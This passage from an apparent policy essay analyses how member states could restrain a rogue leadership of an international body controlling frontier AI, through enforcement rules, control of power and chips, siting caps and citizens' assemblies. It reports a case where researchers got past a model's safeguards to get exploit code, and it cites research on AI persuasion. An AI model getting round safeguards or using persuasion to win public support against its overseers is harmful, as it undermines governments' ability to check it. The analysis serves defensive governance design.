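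These arguments make world domination look doubtful, at least while arsenals remain intact, but they are less reassuring about a leadership that simply stops obeying. Only two of the nine founding members, the United States and Britain, have nuclear weapons, and neither would use them on a data centre in its own or an ally's territory. Members would have to rely on police, soldiers and control of supplies.

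### If the leadership and the board part ways

Forethought treats the project and its governing board as one actor. It separates the two only when discussing private companies, where a chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once the company had AGI. The director of an intergovernmental project could do the same, as could the executives of the contractor that trained the AI.

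*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar 2026), the forum version of the note, supposes in a footnote that any democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If n leaders had to cooperate to do so, the chance that all of them wanted to would be 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 percent for four leaders. But if a director could also seize control alone, and had the same 20 percent chance of wanting to, the total risk would be about 20 percent however many governments were involved. The calculation also assumes that leaders' motives are independent and that no government can act alone, but under the draft treaty the United States could make ordinary decisions by itself.

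One reader who replied to the forum version worried that global governance would have a single point of failure. Another thought that officials who controlled AGI would probably use it for their own benefit, as a company's leaders might.

The most useful question for a drafter is how long someone would need to control the AI to gain a decisive advantage. Pimpale asks whether a few hours would be enough for a rogue employee, or a few days for a military coup. If members need two months to notice a problem and agree on a response, as in the earlier example, they can stop only attempts that take longer than that. Safeguards against faster attempts have to work without a board meeting.

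### Enforcement rules for a charter

A charter could forbid the AI body to have any enforcement arm. The leadership could still find and report breaches, but it would have no troops, no offensive cyber unit and no power to disable a member's chips. The draft treaty contains no such rule. One difficulty is that the body would need guards, whom the IAEA's statute includes among that agency's staff. The charter should therefore limit their number, weapons and area of operation. If the guard force grew faster than the sites it protected, that would suggest the rule was failing. The drawback of the rule is that the body could do nothing if members ignored its reports.

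The charter could also separate inspection from sanction, so that the people who gather the evidence don't decide the penalty. In MIRI's design, a technical body inspects, a council of states judges, and the states impose the penalties. A director who invented a breach would then have to persuade governments before it could be punished. But the leadership could still decide where to inspect, so members should be able to demand inspections, as they can under MIRI's plan.

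Enforcement can be very slow when one body finds a breach and another must act on it. The IAEA's board "deliberated for years" before it found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026). The board then took another 15 months to vote, by 23 to three with eight abstentions, to report the breach to the Security Council (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). That delay is more than twice as long as China's current lag behind the United States in AI. The Council is unlikely to act on the report, because Russia and China can veto any measure.

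MIRI's plan reduces the delay by giving states five days to answer an inquiry. Its technical body can also pause an alarming training run, and its head can change key thresholds for up to 30 days without the council's approval. An AI body could have a similar power to order a pause that expires unless members confirm it. A mistaken 30-day pause would waste about $700 million at a one-gigawatt data centre, based on Epoch AI's estimate that such a centre costs $8.5 billion a year. If the leadership repeatedly ordered a new pause just as the last one ended, that would show it was making an emergency power permanent.

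If members carry out the sanctions, the body cannot coerce anyone without them. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025) describes the UN version, in which member states are legally required to implement the Security Council's decisions. Some may do so half-heartedly, particularly if they trade with the violator. The strongest members would also have the most influence over who suffered, since their sanctions hurt most. A charter could at least bar the accused member from voting, which would close the gap in the draft treaty. MIRI's council decides unanimously and initially consists of the United States and China, so each could block a finding against itself. States could still act on their own, with targeted cyber or military attacks as a last resort, but that gives up much of the restraint that separation provides.

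Finally, the charter could ban the body from having certain capabilities. The IAEA's statute forbids the agency from letting its assistance be used for any military purpose. The draft treaty contains a promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, but lists it among the benefits for countries in good standing, which a country can lose by a two-thirds vote. A ban on owning weapons or the factories that make them would be stronger, and inspectors could check compliance.

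A ban on cyber capability would be much harder to enforce, because a model that can find flaws in software can help either to repair or to exploit them. The charter could instead forbid the body from keeping tools for attacking other countries' systems, or from running its models against those systems without the owner's consent. The body would then have to ask a member to stop an outsider's dangerous project, which would take longer. Its leaders would probably seek exceptions for defensive research, and each exception would give them more means to act alone.

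## What frontier AI itself needs from states

An international body that controlled frontier AI and had its own income, AI staff and robot guards would still need somewhere to put its machines, power to run them and, eventually, replacements. States control the land, most of the electricity and the trade in chips, so the body might only exchange its old dependences for new ones. The new dependences would help its member states if they, rather than other states, controlled these inputs and if losing them would affect the body soon enough to matter.

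| Input | Who controls it | How concentrated it is | When a cutoff takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Host state | About three-quarters of AI compute was in the United States in 2025 | Hours, if police can enter |
| Electricity | Host state, unless the site generates its own | Same as land | Seconds to days, depending on backup |
| Network links | Host state and its telecoms companies | Same as land | At once for customers, hardly at all for a training run at one site |
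| Legal permission | Host state, and the home state of any contractor | All of Forethought's candidate contractors are American or American-owned | Hours |
| Physical protection | Host state's police and armed forces | Same as land | Only when someone attacks |
| New chips | Taiwan, the United States and South Korea | One Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip | Months to years |
| Chipmaking equipment | The Netherlands, Japan, the United States and Germany | One to three companies for many steps | Years |

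### Power, networks and chips

A data centre needs a constant supply of electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in its November list. The site's computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Diesel generators could not supply that much power for long. At a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, one day at full power would take more than six million litres of diesel, or about 180 tanker lorries. A leadership in open conflict with its host state could not get those lorries past the police.

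New data centers may be harder for their host states to switch off. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) reports that, in the first half of 2026, the largest proposed sites were meant to generate all their own power off the public grid. A gas-fired plant would still need a pipeline, which the host could close. But a nuclear reactor typically runs for 18 months or more on one load of fuel, so the host would have to send people in to stop it.

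Cutting the network links would end the body's sales immediately, but a training run inside a single site could continue. Cutting them would also disconnect the members' monitoring and any remote shutdown switch, so the members would need someone at the site.

An embargo on new chips works much more slowly, because the body would keep the chips it already had. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world's stock of AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose the AI body owns the equivalent of 1.6 million, or 9 percent of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has slightly more, at 1.7 million. If every supplier stopped selling to the body while the world's stock kept growing at the same rate, the body's share would fall below 3 percent after one year and below 1 percent after two.

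During those two years, the body could finish any training run it had already started, and better software would let it do more with the same chips. An embargo could therefore contain a rebellious body over several years, but it would not stop a director who needed only four months. If the chips had cryptographic locks that members had to keep renewing, the body would need the members' cooperation even to use chips it already owned.

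American controls on sales to China are the closest real case of such an embargo. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. But smuggling and domestic production weaken embargoes. Trade data are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia, which is about 8 percent of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028.

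### A consortium that holds the whole supply chain

Forethought has in mind a coalition that contains the whole chip supply chain, but the nine founding members in its draft treaty leave out Taiwan, the home of TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. The members include the home countries of Nvidia, of the leading memory manufacturers, and of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. Taiwan could refuse to supply the body, although its factories depend on machines from the founding members.

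If Taiwan joined, countries outside the treaty would have almost nothing left to withhold from the body, but members would in some ways gain leverage. If the body's leaders defied the members, they could find no other large supplier, since Huawei produces so few chips. And because making a leading chip requires every step in the supply chain, each government that controlled a step could block the body's growth.

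### The withdrawal of June 2026

The members' fastest tool might be a legal order rather than chips or electricity. The US government used such an order against a frontier developer in June 2026.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

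According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

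The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it needs an export licence. The department has often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that, unlike licence applications, these letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

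It was also unclear whether the department had the power to issue the order. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department control such access, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But Anthropic had complied on the day the order was issued, and the suit was still pending when the government backed down.

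On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that by then the company had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic also committed to giving the government expanded early access to important new models, technical staff to work with its evaluators, and significant compute for testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation.

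One government took a frontier model off the market three days after its release, without needing physical access to a data centre. The nine governments in Forethought's treaty would probably have taken longer to agree on such a step. DW reports that the same government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and Kessler told Congress in July that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

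A host could use the same power for bad reasons. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Because the Department of War had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February, some observers suspected that the government had singled it out. Whether or not they were right, an AI body would have no guarantee that its host acted only on safety grounds.

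The case is weaker evidence that a host could stop a disobedient leadership. The order restricted access to finished models but did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones. Anthropic obeyed under protest, so nobody learned what the government would have done if the company had refused. Anthropic is also an American company with no immunity from American law, whereas a treaty body could argue that the export rules did not apply to it. Under the draft treaty, however, the government could send its order to the American contractor that builds and runs the AI.

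An order with the same wording would also do a different kind of damage to an AI body based in the United States. Anthropic lost customers and the work of some employees on these models. The AI body would have to shut out eight of its nine founding governments and every engineer they had lent, while its American staff carried on, so a rule meant to keep AI away from foreigners would give the host government control of the body. The administration's newer framework for releasing models might have a similar effect, but it is unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that America's allies can lose access to a frontier model overnight and predicts that more of them will try to build their own.

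### Attacks on data centres

Host states also protect data centres from other countries. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby (Fortune, 2026). Cloud companies divide a region into separate zones so that a failure in one leaves the others running, but the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article describes the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months (Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*).

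An AI body might attract such attacks more than a cloud company does. Forethought thinks that countries left out of a project that could become a world government would be more likely to take drastic steps, including military strikes. The body would therefore want a host with good air defences. But the host would gain little leverage over a disobedient director, because withdrawing protection has no effect until somebody attacks, and an attack could destroy machines that belong to all the members.

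### What immunities would do

A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an international organization and the state where it has its offices. It usually bars police and other officials from entering the premises without the organization's consent. Such agreements and related treaties commonly protect the organization's property from search and seizure, and exempt the organization from lawsuits and from restrictions on imports and exports for its official use. The UN's 1947 agreement with the United States also requires American authorities to treat the UN's needs as equal to those of essential government agencies if utilities such as electricity or water run short.

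These terms stop a host from bullying an organization that belongs to all its members. They would also protect the leadership of an AI body. American officials need the Secretary-General's consent to carry out their duties at UN headquarters. If an AI body copied this rule, a dismissed director could refuse to let the police in, and the police would have to work out whether the dismissal was valid before entering. Because of the exemption from export restrictions, a letter like the one Anthropic received might have no effect. The host could also breach the treaty by turning off the power.

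Immunities cannot physically stop a host state from violating them, and organizations have limited means of responding. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who wanted to address the General Assembly, so the Assembly moved the debate to Geneva. An AI body could not move a gigawatt of computing the same way. Some immunities also have gaps. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that organizations protected only by the general American statute on immunities can be sued over their commercial activities, which would probably include selling AI to companies.

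So the main effect of immunities would be to add delay and doubt, and these favour whoever needs only a few more weeks.

### If one host, or all but one, cut the body off

Suppose the body's 1.6 million chips (counted in H100-equivalents) stand in five countries. The director defies the board and continues a training run that would take the whole fleet another two months, which is 3.2 million chip-months of work. Each host can cut off only the chips on its own soil, and the run continues on the others:

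time to finish = work remaining ÷ chips still running

In a split like the draft treaty's, the United States has half the chips and four other hosts have an eighth each. In an equal split, each of the five countries has a fifth.

| Who cuts the body off | Draft treaty's split | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 months | 2 months |
| One host other than the United States | 2.3 months | 2.5 months |
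| The United States alone | 4 months | 2.5 months |
| Every host except the United States | 4 months | 10 months |
| Every host except one of the others | 16 months | 10 months |

Under the draft treaty's split, a smaller host acting alone would delay the director by about nine days. If the United States sided with the director, the other four hosts together could only double the time the director needs, from two months to four. Under an equal split, those four could extend it to ten months, but no single government could cause much delay on its own.

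The table assumes that the hosts act immediately. If they spent a month deciding, the body would finish half the work in the meantime, and every figure from then on would be half as large. If they took two months, the run would be over. The calculation also assumes that the run can move freely between sites, which makes the director's position look stronger than it is, because long-distance links would probably slow the run down.

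Only a cutoff by all five hosts would stop the body, and even then a site with its own power could keep running. If one small host remained, the body would still have 200,000 chips to run its existing models, about two and a half times the capacity of the large Chinese site in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Delaying a training run therefore does not take away the AI the leadership already has.

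### Siting rules for a charter

A charter could cap the share of the body's compute in any one country. If the cap were a quarter, a director supported by only one host country would need at least eight months to finish a training run that the whole fleet could finish in two months. The cap would have to include sites under construction, because the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If planning applications in one country kept outpacing those elsewhere, the members would know that its share was about to exceed the cap.

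Such a cap would be expensive to meet. Epoch AI's mid-2026 list of more than fifty large data centres has only five outside the United States, in China, Malaysia, Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and Portugal. None of these five countries is a founding member of the draft treaty. The list is incomplete, but even the treaty's milder rule, which puts half the compute outside the United States, would probably require a lot of new construction. More companies are now planning sites elsewhere, and Uptime Institute found that North America's share of planned power at giant data centres fell from 80 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in the first half of 2026.

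New sites also need chips, and Washington could decide which ones grow. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes the Biden administration's unenforced export rule, which would have given 18 countries nearly free access to American chips and capped the number that most others could buy. A similar rule could limit the body's expansion to countries that Washington preferred. The charter could require export licences for all sites before construction starts at any. Frazier expects governments to see dependence on foreign chips, energy or talent as a weakness and try to end it, so hosts may also press for larger shares later.

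The charter could require every site to draw its power from the public grid and limit fuel stored on site to a few days' supply. Host states could then still switch a site off. But blackouts would do more harm, and the body might wait years for a grid connection. If a site needed its own power plant, the host's electricity company could own and operate it. Requests for extra turbines "for reliability" would be an early sign that the rule was weakening.

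In its headquarters agreements, the body could accept inviolability for its offices and archives but not for its data halls. Hosts could enter those halls after a vote of the members, without the director's consent. Hosts would promise in advance to cut the power after such a vote, and the agreement would state that doing so was not a breach. The vote needs a higher threshold than the draft treaty's simple majority, or the United States could authorize its own police to take over half the body's compute.

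Members also need protection from a host that acts without a vote. Each host could promise not to apply export controls to the body, its contractors or its members' citizens unless the members agree, and write that promise into national law before the first chips arrive. A later legislature could repeal the law, but not quickly. The members should also keep a record of informal requests from hosts, because the body's leaders may comply with them to stay on good terms with a host, even without an order.

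The body's headquarters could be in a country that hosts none of its data centres. The state that controls the director's visa and bank account would then not control the data centres, and a director who fell out with that government could not take refuge in one. The data centres should be far enough apart that one war could not disable most of them. But each additional host country is another government that has to cooperate before the members can shut everything down.

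## Could public support replace the consent of governments?

A government that cuts the power to a data centre has to explain itself to its citizens. If those citizens get medical advice or school tutoring from the AI body, they may take its director's side. Public support would then give the leadership the legitimacy that has so far come from governments.

### Two sources of legitimacy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf proposed two grounds on which the European Union could justify its authority. Input legitimacy comes from participation by the people, and output legitimacy comes from solving problems for them. According to *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019), researchers later extended the distinction to other international bodies, usually under the names procedure and performance. Many of them study legitimacy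 as people's belief that a body uses its authority appropriately, which is separate from whether it does. The leaders of a body in conflict with its member states would need people to hold this belief, but it would not have to be true.

International bodies have little input legitimacy of their own. Only member governments vote for the head of the WHO, for example. Citizens elect a government, which sends a delegate to vote on the board, so the body gets its authority from those governments. Output legitimacy can do without this chain because people can see the benefits for themselves, as when a medicine cures them.

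The body's leadership could try to use public support to bypass governments by delivering something valuable directly to people. For this to work, people would have to credit the body for the benefit, want it to keep its powers, and press their governments to comply.

Cash payments would be too small to turn many voters against their governments. In the earlier example, a body with a $20 billion yearly surplus could pay everyone on Earth about $2.50 a year. If it paid only the roughly 760 million people in the draft treaty's nine founding countries, each would get about $26. AI services could be worth far more to people than they cost the body to run, and users would see the body's name every day. But medicines need approval from national regulators, and tutoring in schools needs the consent of education ministries, so governments could block some of the most visible benefits before people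 came to value them.

### What makes people accept an international body

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg ran a survey experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Some participants read a short positive statement about the UN's work on security or climate, or about the International Monetary Fund's work on financial crises. One statement, for example, said that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. These participants then rated their confidence in the organization from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without reading a statement.

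| What the statement described | Type | Increase in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Performance | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Performance | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | Performance | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.26 |

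All six effects were statistically significant, and neither procedure nor performance clearly mattered more. An AI body could therefore gain some support from results alone, but people who liked its medicine might still object to how it made decisions. The effects varied by field. Five of the six statements raised confidence in the IMF, only the two about democracy did so for the UN's security work, and none had a significant effect for climate. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may expect more from organizations with more authority. If so, people would hold an AI body to demanding standards for both procedure and performance.

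The effects are small, at most about half a point on the scale, but participants read only one sentence, so the experiment may understate the effect of years of experience. Dellmuth and colleagues also describe two earlier findings with opposite implications for an AI body. Edwards found that people judge economic organizations mainly by what they seem to do for their own country's economy, which favours a body that delivers benefits. Johnson found that people see organizations as less legitimate when major states have a special say in them, as the United States does under the draft treaty.

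### Trust in AI, and in whoever controls it

Surveys suggest that many people already trust AI more than they trust politicians, but the size of the gap depends on the question. The Collective Intelligence Project asked people around the world whether they trusted their chatbot and their elected officials to act in their best interests. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that 58 percent trusted their chatbot and 28 percent trusted their officials. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which covers more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, instead says that 58 percent trust chatbots *more than* their representatives. The two versions match only if nobody trusted both chatbots and officials. The separate figures imply that between 30 and 58 percent trusted a chatbot but not officials.

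In one survey round of about 1,058 people, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 50 percent trusted their chatbot to act in their interest, but only 38 percent thought AI would make better decisions for them than government representatives. The second figure is closer to measuring the support a director would need to defy member governments. Participants also trusted chatbots much more than the companies that build them. An international AI body would own the chatbot, so people might trust it only as much as they now trust those companies.

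Opinion also differs by region. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, September 2026) reports Gallup's finding that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, although worry is high in Western ones. Americans are particularly wary. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A poll cited in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) found that 63 percent of Americans favour pausing AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards are in place.

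An AI body would probably find its most willing supporters in countries whose governments have the least power over it. Most of the founding governments that control its chips and data centres answer to Western publics that are worried about AI. An American president who shut down a disobedient AI project might well be more popular afterwards.

Public support would also depend on which country or bloc people associate with the body, and no single sponsor would make it popular everywhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in 25 countries, in which a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. But a larger Pew survey in 2026, with more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, found several places where people trust China more than the European Union or the United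 States. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka among them.

### Could AI turn approval into pressure?

The leadership would also control an AI that is unusually good at persuading people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models for an average of nine minutes. Each model was told to argue for a particular position. The most persuasive one moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Among participants in one of the experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

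A monopoly on the largest models would add little to the body's power to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training computation makes a model 1.6 points more persuasive. When they had a second AI model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, a small, freely available model went from about 6 points to 9, which put it level with a much larger commercial one. Governments without a frontier model could therefore answer the body's campaign with AI of their own.

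They would do worse if they relied on human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared for the task and could win cash bonuses. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

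A director who changes people's minds gains little unless they then act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The models that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with the petition, whereas opinions changed mostly among those who did not. Benefits might therefore matter more than propaganda at first, because they would create sympathizers whom AI could later persuade to act.

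The UK AI Security Institute found that about 13 percent of eligible British voters used chatbots for political information around the 2024 election. If the same share of a country's 50 million voters had a conversation like those in the experiment, and this led another 19.7 percent of them to sign a petition, it would gain roughly 1.3 million signatures. But the participants in the experiment were paid to have the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily get that much attention outside a survey.

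A signature also involves almost no effort or risk. No one in these studies was asked to support an international body against their own government in a dispute, let alone to strike or break the law for it. Even strong support could fade if the benefits stopped, and continuing them would require electricity and market access, which governments control.

Members could still withhold electricity, chips and police from a director with public support, but ministers might hesitate because doing so could hurt them politically. In the earlier examples, one host country that stayed on the director's side could keep a training run going, so the leadership would not have to win over the world's public and could concentrate on voters in one country with a close election and a nervous government. Under the draft treaty, that country would be the United States, since its government alone can block the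 director's dismissal.

### The case for a global citizens' assembly

The case for giving authority to the public directly rather than through governments is serious, because the governments in the draft treaty represent less than a tenth of the world's population, and they and the AI companies keep much of what they decide secret. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, which Landemore (2026) wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argues for a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

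The essay compares the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter settles for the hare only after he stops trusting the others to stay. For AI, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a country, racing is worth 4 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the rival also slows down, the country should slow down when

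10p > 4, or p > 0.4

A country that sees a 30 percent chance that its rivals will hold back will race, while one with the same goals that sees a 60 percent chance will not. On this view, countries need assurance more than they need a world authority to coerce them. Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires verification and a witness whom all parties believe. Evaluators who work by agreement with AI companies, and judge them by the companies' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government.

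The assembly might be easier to believe than an evaluator under contract, but it would have no inspectors of its own, so it would rely on others to tell it what was happening inside the data centres. If the AI body's leaders provided that information, the assembly would be vouching for evidence it could not check.

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month earlier, proposes a quicker way to begin. AI companies would first use their chatbots, several of which reach about a billion people a month, to ask the public what AI should and should never do. That could produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online, and local and national assemblies would lead up to a final global one, which the UN would be the natural body to convene. The result would not be legally binding, but it might gain influence over decades,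 as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did.

The plan can build on online discussions that Meta held in 2022 with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Landemore acknowledges its weaknesses, including evidence that AI models express a narrower range of moral values than real populations do. The plan also needs governments to provide official standing, public money and a promise to act on the results, so even here public authority would add to the consent of governments but could not fully replace it.

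Others doubt the method itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on temporary, randomly selected groups and should study the lasting publics that democracies rely on. A temporary assembly would indeed be poorly suited to monitoring a director for ten years. Weinberg (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions still lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

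### Would an assembly restrain the leadership or free it?

The answer depends mainly on whether the assembly's approval is required in addition to the board's or can replace it. Suppose the leadership proposes 100 projects, and the board and the assembly would each independently approve 60 of them. If a project needs approval from both, about 36 go ahead. If either is enough, about 84 do, and the leadership can take projects the board rejects to the assembly and claim public support for those it approves.

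The reverse is true for dismissals. If the board and the assembly would each independently vote to remove a guilty director 60 percent of the time, letting either body dismiss alone would remove 84 percent of guilty directors, while requiring both to agree would remove only 36 percent.

The assembly's members could also be easy to influence. In an assembly of 300, 180 members might oppose a proposal from the leadership. If the body's AI converted 48 percent of them, as in the experiment with debaters, and lost no supporters, 206 members would be in favour, just over two-thirds. With the best human result, 34 percent, 181 would be in favour. Real assemblies hear both sides and their members talk to each other, so the effect would probably be smaller. But a leadership that supplied the briefings, the translations and the AI that summarized the discussion would have many chances to influence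 the outcome.

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and review afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. Both jobs would restrain the leadership without giving it a second source of permission. One Project, which campaigns for public control of AI, would go further, with a Global AI Assembly and democratic sharing of the wealth AI creates. If one assembly both judged the leadership and distributed the body's profits, its members would have a reason to be lenient with a director who increased the payments.

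### Keeping benefits and publicity out of the leadership's hands

The charter could require benefits to be paid through member governments. Ministers would then get much of the credit, and a director could not easily present the money as a personal gift. But a corrupt government might keep the money. A fixed formula for dividing the benefits would stop the leadership from rewarding friendly countries, whoever makes the payments.

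Forethought's draft treaty would give 10 percent of the surplus to countries in good standing, with half split equally among them and half split by population. With a yearly surplus of $20 billion, 190 countries and 8 billion people, a country of 100,000 people would receive about $5.3 million, or $53 a person. A country of a billion would receive about $130 million, or 13 cents a person. The money could matter to the government of a very small state, but would do little to win public support in a large one.

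The formula covers only profits, though. Countries in good standing may also buy access to the organization's AI, and the treaty text does not fix the price. The organization's leaders could still offer discounts, free trials or early access to new medicines where they wanted support. The charter should apply the formula to these benefits as well, with exceptions that the board approves for emergencies such as epidemics. Members would have reason to worry if a growing share of benefits fell outside the formula, particularly in countries about to hold an election or an important vote on the organization.

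A second rule would restrict the body's own campaigning, for example by banning political advertising, grants to campaign groups, and messages that ask users to contact their representatives. The rule should also cover contractors, which might have hundreds of millions of users of their own. The charter could still let an office that reports to the board publish factual replies, so that the body can correct false claims by a hostile government. A sharp rise in that office's budget during a dispute would probably mean it was doing more than correcting errors.

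Limits on the models' output are harder to write. In the debating experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI that had to write messages of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before each one. It lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against the AI, but it was still as persuasive as they were, and a body could run millions of copies at once. A speed limit would also inconvenience people using the models for ordinary tasks such as homework.

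The charter could instead stop the models from arguing for the body's own interests. AI changes opinions mainly by supplying large numbers of factual claims, which a ban on emotional appeals would miss. The methods that made models more persuasive in the 2025 experiments also made them less accurate, so auditors should check the models' factual claims about the body. Calls to action are easier to define. A model could be allowed to explain a dispute between the body and a government when a user asks, but not to suggest signing petitions, donating or protesting.

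Auditors could test this rule with the researchers' method. They would have some people discuss the body with its own model and others with an outside model, then compare their opinions. If people who used the body's model were clearly more favourable to the body, the auditors would have grounds to examine the model's training. They need the outside model for comparison because honest information might also raise support.

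If the charter includes a citizens' assembly, the leadership should have no part in choosing its members. An independent office, with several years' funding that the director cannot cut, could draw them by lot. The assembly would need to choose its own experts and use AI that the body does not control. It could ask the board to investigate or dismiss the director, but could not authorize anything the board had refused. The assembly would take time and money to run, and a few hundred people cannot represent every country well. The leadership might also regain influence through small services, such as drafting the questions or lending staff to write the report, so the assembly should publish who did this work.

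## Could member states afford to leave?

Members that cannot control an AI body could still leave it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organization that is getting worse. Its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change by complaining, voting or bargaining, which he called voice. An organization has more reason to listen to members who might otherwise leave, but a threat to leave gives a member little influence if everyone knows that the member could not bear the consequences.

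The option to leave can also weaken the pressure that complaints put on an organization. Hirschman observed that Nigeria's railways gave poor service even though they competed with lorries. The customers who cared most about quality had switched to lorries and no longer complained to the railways, while public money made up for the lost fares. An AI body with a large income of its own might likewise be glad to see its most critical member go. A threat to leave works only if the member could bear the consequences of leaving and the body or its other members want it to stay.

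### How the cost of leaving grows

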